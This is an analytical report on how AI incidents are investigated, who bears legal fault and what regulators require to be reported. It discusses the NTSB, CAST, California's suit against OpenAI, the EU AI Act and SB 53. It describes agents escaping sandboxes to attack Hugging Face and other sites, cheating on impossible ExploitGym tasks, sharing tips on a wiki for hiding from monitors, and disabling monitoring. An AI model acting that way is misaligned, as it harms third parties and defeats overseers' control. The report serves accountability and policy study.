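A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this to accounting, where people would generally see a conflict of interest if an accountant had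 lived with or dated someone under audit.

The October terms address some of these objections. METR can now publish over Anthropic's objections, and it may be able to hire more people, having reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The company compares it to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. That comparison is too generous to Anthropic, mainly because a bank can't send its examiners home.

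Even a fully independent investigator would lack settled standards to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This is a strong reason to keep a public file of evidence, as the NTSB does. A trusted investigator's summary can settle what happened in one case, but other researchers need the evidence itself to develop better methods for later cases.

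### A government board without subpoenas

The United States has already tried a government board to review major cyber incidents. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members came from federal agencies and companies such as Google. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

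The board could still criticize a company bluntly. In 2024 it reported on an intrusion in which hackers linked to China had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. It concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and Microsoft corrected a public statement in response to the board's questions. Microsoft had cooperated, but a company that refused would have faced no penalty from the board.

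The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telecoms companies. Congress had never written the board into law, which made it easy to shut down. A statute gives only partial protection. In May 2025 President Trump removed the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

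| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By law, with subpoenas | By invitation, for six days. Transcripts and some staff, but not the main model | By agreement, for eight weeks at first. Transcripts and staff | Voluntary cooperation |
| Independence | Federal agency with some legal protection for its members | Unpaid, but dependent on OpenAI for access and computing credits | Anthropic can end the arrangement | The department chose the members and could dismiss them |
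| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | The four incidents, including material from outside their dates | Major cyber incidents, including the conduct of the companies involved |
| Publication | Preliminary facts at about 30 days, then a public file and a probable cause | Published in August. OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic has no veto but can redact set categories. METR had listed no report by 5 November | Public reports |
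| Legal use | Nobody can use the board's conclusions in a damages suit | No special bar | No special bar | No special bar |

No law bars a plaintiff from trying to use METR's findings against OpenAI under the ordinary rules of evidence. Developers' lawyers will know this when the next incident happens, and it may affect whether companies invite outside investigators. A legal bar like the one that covers NTSB reports might make companies more willing to cooperate. It would be hard to justify for a private investigation whose scope the developer helped to set, because the company could then keep unwelcome conclusions out of court by choosing who reached them.

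### Proposals for a standing investigator

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The proposals that followed the 2026 incidents differ mainly in whether a developer could refuse an outside investigation. METR's proposal relies on companies to let independent researchers in. In a September post that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer host embedded evaluators, whose job would include reporting incidents. Anthropic notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Some critics of OpenAI's terms want a law requiring a company to accept an outside investigation of any incident above a set severity.

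Only the last of these would have given investigators a right to ask about OpenAI's safeguards. Embedded evaluators would still be useful alongside a board with legal powers, because they might notice an incident that no victim had detected and that the board would otherwise not know to investigate.

A board for AI could copy much of the NTSB's design, including the use of developers' engineers as technical parties to investigations. It would need to act faster to save evidence, because a developer can delete a model or overwrite a log in seconds, while aircraft wreckage usually survives until investigators arrive. The board would need the power to order a company to preserve models and logs before anyone knew how serious the incident was. It would also need a safe way to rerun a dangerous model, perhaps on the developer's own machines under supervision.

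The board would itself become a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An investigator that held several developers' transcripts and details of their security flaws would attract more capable attackers.

A board would have to be selective because there are so many incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The board could ask for a short factual report on each case and fully investigate only those in which agents reached outsiders' systems or staff ignored a clear warning.

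AI incident investigations would also need an international rule about which country leads. In aviation, Annex 13 normally has the country where the crash happened lead the investigation, but OpenAI's agents wrote on a German wiki from servers that may have been anywhere. The closest equivalent to the aviation rule would put Germany in charge, while an American company would hold most of the evidence. German investigators would depend on the United States to obtain it, so an international agreement would have to require that help.

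## How cause becomes responsibility

An investigation can establish what contributed to an incident without settling who should be held responsible. A contributing cause is anything that helped bring about the harm. Fault means a person or company took less care than they should have. Legal liability means a court can order them to pay or to change what they do. It also depends on the law that applies and on what the other side can prove.

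### From cause to fault

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or omission. At the dental-supplies firm, the agent would have failed if the contractor had closed the internet connection, if Company D had checked it, or if the firm had chosen a stronger password. All of these omissions pass the test, but so does Company D's decision to train the model at all, so the test does little to narrow down the causes.

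The test can also let people off too easily. If two contractors each leave a connection open, each can argue that the agent would have got out through the other's connection. California's courts therefore ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so they can hold both contractors responsible.

Foreseeability rules out more causes. A court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm, even if they could not have predicted the exact victim or method. Company D's contractor could easily have foreseen that a hacking agent with an open connection might attack a stranger. People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, so the best evidence of foreseeability is usually what staff wrote before the incident.

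Foreseeable harm isn't always someone's fault, because precautions cost money and no test is completely safe. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the trade-off as a formula. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Company D could have tested the connection for $200, the chance of a break-in without the test was 1 in 200, and a break-in would cost its victims $300,000. The expected loss is $1,500, so skipping the test was careless. Judges rarely have figures this neat, but the formula explains why a cheap check that nobody made looks so bad in court.

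### Anthropic, Irregular and the open connection

None of Anthropic's four break-ins would have happened if the internet connection in the test environment that Irregular supplied had been closed, so the open connection was a but-for cause. Anthropic's prompts may have been another, because they wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on targets.

For the prompts, Anthropic's reruns replay the event with one thing changed, which courts can almost never do. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns, but in only 23% when the site displayed a banner refusing access. If the banner never provokes an attack, it would have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks in the unedited reruns ((69 − 23) / 69). American courts sometimes reason this way about toxic chemicals, treating exposure as the probable cause of an illness if it more than doubles the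 risk.

By this reasoning, the lack of a banner was probably a but-for cause of the break-in. Nobody would blame the victim for that, because a company has no duty to post notices for someone else's AI agents. The lack of a firm note from the operator was also a cause, since adding one cut the attacks to zero in the reruns. The reruns give similar evidence of causation for both omissions, but it is reasonable to blame Anthropic for the second because it wrote the prompts and could have told its agent where to stop in one sentence.

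Irregular's share of the fault depends on what it had agreed to supply. If the contract called for a sealed environment, Irregular failed to deliver one. If the contract allowed internet access, Anthropic's staff should not have written prompts saying there was none. Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding could fit either case, and it is one party's account.

When a California court finds two companies responsible for the same harm, the victim can generally collect all of its financial losses from either one, and the companies can argue about their shares afterwards. A company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work. A victim would probably argue that running AI agents trained to hack qualifies.

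### ExploitGym's impossible tasks

The agents that looked for ways to cheat on ExploitGym usually had one of its impossible tasks. These tasks therefore probably contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but they were far from sufficient to cause it. At least 30% of the tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it distributed the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 agents got an impossible one, but only about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

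ExploitGym's creators could foresee that a broken task would spoil test scores. A break-in at another company was much harder for them to foresee, because it also required a leaky sandbox and a model with its safeguards switched off, both of which OpenAI controlled.

OpenAI was better placed to expect trouble. In 2024 it asked programmers to check part of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, and discarded about two-thirds of the tasks they reviewed for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini then showed in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) that models often cheat when given impossible coding tasks. ExploitGym's flaws help explain why the agents misbehaved, but they do little to excuse OpenAI.

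### Reviews that set blame aside

Engineers often keep fault out of an investigation because people are more willing to describe their mistakes if they don't expect punishment. In a blameless review, which companies such as Etsy and Google popularised in the 2010s, reviewers assume that staff had reasons for what they did and ask why it seemed sensible at the time.

In a blameless review of OpenAI's alert of 27 June, reviewers would ask what the on-call staff could see when they advised letting the run continue. Scanning is normal in a cybersecurity evaluation, but the agents' improvised message board should have been more worrying. Reviewers would then ask whether OpenAI had given its staff any rule for when to stop a run. If it hadn't, adding one would do more good than disciplining an engineer.

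Blameless review can coexist with legal liability, because courts generally hold a company liable for its employees' carelessness at work. A plaintiff can therefore sue OpenAI without blaming whoever was on call. But blameless review is a poor way to judge executives, because they decide how much time and staff a test gets. A company could also use the word "blameless" to avoid saying who made a decision.

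Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a more thorough method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). CAST treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events that began with somebody's error. Analysts define the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, then map everyone who had some control, including managers and outside organisations. They ask what each person or organisation was responsible for, what they believed, and why their decisions made sense to them. Finally, the analysts look for system-wide weaknesses, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

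CAST is well suited to analysing the test that Britain's AISI ran in July with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because several organisations had some control over what happened. The hazard was an agent acting on a real system without the system owner's permission.

| Who | What they controlled | Known weakness | What a CAST analyst would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Instructions, internet access and monitoring | Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had built the monitoring for this purpose | Why did staff think this monitoring was good enough for agents on the open internet? |
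| Anthropic and OpenAI | The models' training, and what they told testers about the models | Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed | Had either company seen similar behaviour, and did it warn AISI? |
| GitHub | Its own defences against malicious code | An agent tried to slip such code into a public project | Could GitHub have recognised the agent sooner? |

AISI's decision to switch on internet access was a but-for cause of everything the agents did outside its laboratory. The decision may still have been reasonable, since testers can't measure some abilities offline. AISI is more likely to be at fault for its monitoring, because it knew that it was giving capable agents access to real systems. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic or OpenAI for a connection that neither controlled. But if either knew about this behaviour and didn't warn AISI, it would share the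 fault.

CAST doesn't rank causes, and a report that finds weaknesses everywhere can leave readers thinking that nobody in particular had to act. Such a report can improve the next test, but a court has to decide whether the parties before it are responsible.

### "Went rogue" and "hacked"

A reporter's choice of words can assign blame before anyone has investigated. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) opens by describing OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue. It later reports the state's complaint about missing safeguards, but people who read only the first line would not learn that OpenAI chose to test the models with some safeguards off, or that its staff let a run continue after an alert. In AISI's case, saying "the AI went rogue" would hide that the testers had switched on internet access.

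Writing that "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" is the opposite mistake, because it suggests that somebody at OpenAI decided to do it. State officials have come close to saying this. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it had "unleashed" a model, and California's complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

The difference matters in criminal law. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and California's equivalent requires them to act knowingly. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the attack, but this isn't a confession to hacking. A report can accurately say that "agents that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off broke into Hugging Face", which includes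 the company's decision to test them that way.

### How much proof a court needs

American courts use three main standards of proof. The percentages in this table are rounded averages from a survey of federal judges that the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982. The law sets a percentage only for the first standard, which means anything over 50%.

| Standard | Meaning | Judges' average | Example |
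|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | 55% | Most civil claims, including California's against OpenAI |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | 75% | Punitive damages in California |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | 90% | Criminal convictions |

A finding of liability is weaker evidence of fault than many readers assume, because the civil standard of proof requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A judge who thinks there is a 55% chance that OpenAI was at fault should find against it. Courts also usually apply the standard to each part of a claim separately. If a claim has three independent parts and each is 70% likely, each meets the standard, although the chance that all three are true is only about 34%.

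A company that wins in court hasn't necessarily shown that it was careful, because the other side may have lacked evidence. A settlement proves even less, since companies often settle without admitting fault.

Both sides in a case about AI agents will probably need expert witnesses, and a judge decides which experts can testify. In federal court, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, and whether other experts accept it. California judges exclude speculative opinions and require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field.

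An expert who matches OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's logs should have little difficulty getting that analysis admitted under either set of rules. Reruns are newer but easy to explain, and the other side can repeat them if it has the model. Results from Anthropic's tool for turning activations into English would be much harder to get admitted, because even Anthropic considers them weak evidence. Labels from AI analysts would raise questions about their error rates, which nobody has measured well.

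Expert witnesses in California can't present facts about the case as true just because they read them in someone else's report. To use the METR and Redwood findings, the state may have to obtain the transcripts or call the investigators as witnesses. It will have less trouble with OpenAI's public statements, because the rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words against it.

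### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. It names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", placeholders for defendants the state might identify later. The state makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't necessarily have first-hand knowledge.

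The state makes two legal claims, public nuisance and unfair competition. Deception is part of the unfair competition claim, not a separate claim.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or river. California argues that OpenAI's tests threaten anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against them. Whether a court will extend nuisance law this far is uncertain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected local governments' nuisance claims against opioid makers because the governments hadn't shown that the companies' marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

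The state also has to persuade the court that there is still something to stop. OpenAI can reply that it has fixed the flaws behind the July attack. California's best answer may be more recent evidence. According to Boone, Bonta pointed to OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception under it, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, while breaking its internal policies. The outcome may depend on how specific the assurances were, because a promise of constant oversight can be checked against staffing records and logs,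 while a promise to take safety seriously is too vague to be false.

The complaint's main argument about fault is that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is convincing on foreseeability, since OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and so clearly knew they might get out. It is harder to say whether OpenAI took enough care. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which helps OpenAI's case, but its staff had already seen agents using unauthorised message boards.

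The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment in the weeks before the attack. If staff recognised a sign and did nothing, that would support the claim that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public, whereas failing to notice the signs would support a case about poor monitoring.

California cites several other incidents to show a pattern. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving the German wiki, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and RubyGems, a public library of software. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, and that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

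### The 80 incidents

In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI's alleged admission about losing control of its agents, which can happen without an agent leaving its developer's own network. The complaint's opening summary doesn't give the number of cases that reached outsiders, though readers could easily take Bonta's statement to mean 80 attacks on other companies.

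The number also matters less for the penalties than it might seem. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger figure. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, in a case where the trial judge had counted brochures and other communications individually. The court orders California wants, and its demand that OpenAI give up profits, could also matter more than a penalty for each incident.

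### What OpenAI has admitted

The state's California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release, summarises the same accusations as the complaint, so the two don't corroborate each other. Here is how the main assertions stand when checked against other evidence:

| What California asserts | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | Admitted and independently found | OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's logs, and the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied |
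| Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days | Independently found | METR and Redwood counted about 700 agents, and Hugging Face estimated the duration |
| OpenAI omitted some safeguards during the tests | Admitted | OpenAI's July statement |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Admitted | OpenAI's own account |
| Agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems | Partly admitted | OpenAI's August report acknowledged, according to Xinhua, that agents had compromised parts of its research infrastructure |
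| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs | Partly admitted | OpenAI has described the June alert and the advice to let the run continue, but not as a failure of care |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Alleged | The state says that OpenAI told it so |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged | Depends on the exact statements and on internal records |
| The attack was foreseeable | Alleged | A judgement for the court, although the sandbox and the earlier warnings support it |
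| OpenAI refused to give the state full details | Alleged and disputed | OpenAI says that it engaged constructively |

The admissions mostly concern what happened. California still has to prove most of what would make OpenAI liable.

### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report", notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The statement did not address the figure of more than 80 incidents. The independent report is a weak answer to the lawsuit because the METR and Redwood investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

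Improving safeguards after an incident doesn't prove that the old ones were inadequate. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove carelessness, because companies might otherwise delay making them.

OpenAI's argument that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge could help the state. If the labs had identified it before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. If they identified it only afterwards, the argument is little evidence of what OpenAI should have known.

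Other developers face a similar suit. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. They rely on the same statute, but private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have to show that they lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits cite news reports for incidents such as a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Repeating those reports in a court filing adds no evidence, though they may be accurate.

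California's case is at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had disregarded red flags in a newsletter of 22 November. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's response isn't due before 16 December. OpenAI may file a demurrer, which argues that the state has no valid claim even if every alleged fact is true. If a judge rejected the demurrer, the case would continue, but the judge would not have decided whether the allegations were true.

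### When the defendant holds the evidence

A plaintiff in a case like this has to prove what happened inside the defendant's systems. The law provides several ways to get that evidence, and some ways to proceed without it.

A preservation demand is often the quickest legal step. On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 attorneys general listed 11 categories of material they wanted the company to keep, covering the attack, the unreleased model, earlier intrusions and staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that destroying the material could lead to sanctions. Their letter is not a court order, but it makes it much harder for OpenAI to claim later that it didn't expect a lawsuit.

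The letter is much less useful as evidence of what happened, because it is based on public reporting. It repeats the early explanation that the agents meant to steal an answer key. The METR and Redwood investigators corrected that explanation three weeks later.

A subpoena goes further by ordering a company to hand over evidence. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued one to OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California served its own on 30 September as part of an existing investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). In the lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI sent back "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

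OpenAI could have engaged constructively in meetings and still withheld most of the documents, so its reply doesn't settle the matter. Redactions don't prove obstruction either, because a company can object to an overly broad request and withhold its lawyers' advice. The subpoena and OpenAI's written objections would show which side has the better case. When a company won't comply, the attorney general can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Now that California has sued, it can also demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial.

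When a party gets rid of evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party. Federal courts can draw this inference about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, and California's rule applies to deliberate suppression. An adverse inference seems unlikely for the agents' earlier messages, which OpenAI erased when it reinstalled its software store on 6 July, because the attack on Hugging Face hadn't begun. Deleting transcripts after the letter of 3 August would be far more serious.

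Another California rule may be more useful to the state. If a party offers weak evidence when it could have produced stronger evidence, the court can distrust what it offers. A blog post about monitoring, for example, would be weaker evidence than the monitoring logs. The unreleased model is a harder case. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, which may count as preserving it, but the state's experts would need access to it to rerun the attack.

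### The EU's new presumptions

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in helping people who don't know how a product works internally. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but they don't have to prove fault.

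Suppose Company D sells its agent as a home assistant, and the agent deletes a customer's family photographs. If the customer presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order Company D to disclose relevant evidence, such as the transcript. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If Company D doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

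Disclosure may not be enough, because the customer might receive millions of words of transcript that she can't interpret. If technical complexity makes her claim excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the loss, is likely. The court then presumes that defect or link, and Company D has to produce evidence against it.

These rules would have done little for the victims of the 2026 incidents. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't use it, and it doesn't cover data that people use for professional purposes. A model that a developer only tests internally may also fall outside the directive, because the developer hasn't put it on the market. The European Commission had proposed another directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, including claims by companies, but it announced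 in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A European company attacked by an AI agent therefore has to rely mainly on national law.

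## What must be reported to authorities, and when

Lawsuits over AI incidents can take years, so governments also require some companies to report incidents within days. The European Union and California already require this of developers of the most advanced models, and New York will from 1 January 2027. All three sets of rules leave out many of the events that made news in 2026.

### Duties written for AI

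The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties that are easy to confuse. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating it.

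Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. For these models, the limits of two and 15 days that Nolan attributes to it come from the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and a developer that hasn't signed is bound only by the wording of Article 55.

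The reporting duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty probably has little practical effect until then.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It exempts research and testing before a model's release, and a developer could argue that this covers agents in an evaluation. However, the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could reply that an agent attacking a real company was operating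 in those conditions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote them in full:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
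- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour

The threshold for catastrophic risk is very high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with SB 53, puts it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

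The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it was probably not reportable under SB 53 unless it fell into the fourth category. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". His claim seems right for the first three categories and arguable for the fourth.

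An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered only incidents tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition instead. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

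### Older rules for hacks and data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the duty to report on the organisation responsible for the personal data, which in these cases is usually the victim. If an AI agent copies customer records from a European company, the company normally has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach to tell its data protection authority. The two victims that Anthropic first contacted in July hadn't noticed the break-ins. In such cases, a developer that is slow to warn the victim can also delay the victim's report.

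NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers companies in important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. It applies to incidents that have caused severe disruption and to those "capable of" causing it, so companies don't have to wait for damage before they report.

In the United States, publicly traded companies must disclose a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and companies can't unreasonably delay deciding whether it is. The filing is public. The attorney general can allow a company to file later for national security or public safety.

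| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Certainty required | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | A reasonable likelihood that the model was a cause | Not automatically |
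| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Usually the national market surveillance authority | A reasonable likelihood that the system was a cause | Not automatically |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The developer has discovered an incident | Only through anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
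| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The developer has determined that an incident occurred | Only through the office's annual reports |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Reasonable certainty that a breach occurred | The people affected do, if the risk to them is high |
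| NIS2 | Significant cyber incident at a covered company | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Awareness of the incident. The warning can state suspicions about its cause. | If the authority decides that they should |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cyber incident at a publicly traded company | 4 business days | Securities and Exchange Commission | The company has decided that the incident is material | Yes |

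### When a company "becomes aware"

Most of these deadlines are counted from when a company learns of an incident. On 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. If that was when it learned of the incident, it had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. A company with better monitoring would have learned of the incident sooner and had to report it sooner.

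A developer needs an easy way for customers, outside researchers and its own staff to report incidents, because even better automatic monitoring would not catch every one. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Regulators can discourage slow detection by asking when a company should have known. In 2020 the Irish data protection authority fined Twitter's European subsidiary €450,000 over a data breach. The subsidiary had reported the breach a day after hearing of it, but its American parent had been slow to pass on the news over the Christmas holidays, and the regulator held that the subsidiary should have known several days earlier. An AI regulator could ask the same question about OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

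The developer also decides whether an incident meets the legal definition. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company's internal response plan defines safety incidents broadly, and staff then analyse whether each one is reportable. This order is sensible, because staff shouldn't need a lawyer before they respond to an alert. But an authority normally sees only the incidents the company reports. Regulators could check the company's decisions by inspecting a sample of the incidents it chose not to report.

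### The German wiki as a test of the definitions

OpenAI treated the wiki episode as misalignment rather than a security incident, and The Next Web writes that it looked to the company like a research finding. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but, according to Nolan, would not say when the report arrived.

Serious harm is hard to find in this case. The wiki was almost unused, and the main harms seem to have been thousands of unwanted posts and a moderator's lost time. It is also unclear whether there was a cybersecurity breach, since anyone could edit the wiki. The agents got around a limit on their own web access, but that limit was OpenAI's. The Next Web reasonably concludes that the episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

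SB 53's fourth category comes closest to covering this incident. Nolan reports that agents used the wiki to share tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. They were apparently taking a test about public statistics, so the exception for tests designed to draw out deception probably doesn't apply. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk. Sharing test answers on a dormant wiki is far less serious than 50 deaths, though thousands of agents coordinating without permission could be an early sign of a much worse loss of control. A reasonable regulator could decide either way, so the definition gives developers little guidance.

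After Reuters reported the episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents, in a post quoted by Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It also claimed that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed one, the EU's code. OpenAI and The Next Web are both partly right, because the code sets clear deadlines but has no category that clearly covers this sort of event.

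The date of OpenAI's report would be more informative than confirmation that the report exists. If the report arrived in July, the company told its European regulator long before the public found out. If it arrived after 4 September, OpenAI may have acted only because journalists had the story. The Commission should publish the date, which it could do without exposing any security details.

US Representative Pat Ryan says that he and Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing the date.

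### Early notices and later updates

The AI Act lets a provider meet the Act's short deadlines by submitting an incomplete first report and finishing it later. Signatories of the code must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for staged reports. The receiving authority gives the first report an identification number, which links it to later updates. Reporters mark dates, the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. The template also separates the description of what the system did from the list of suspected causes, so that early guesses aren't recorded as events.

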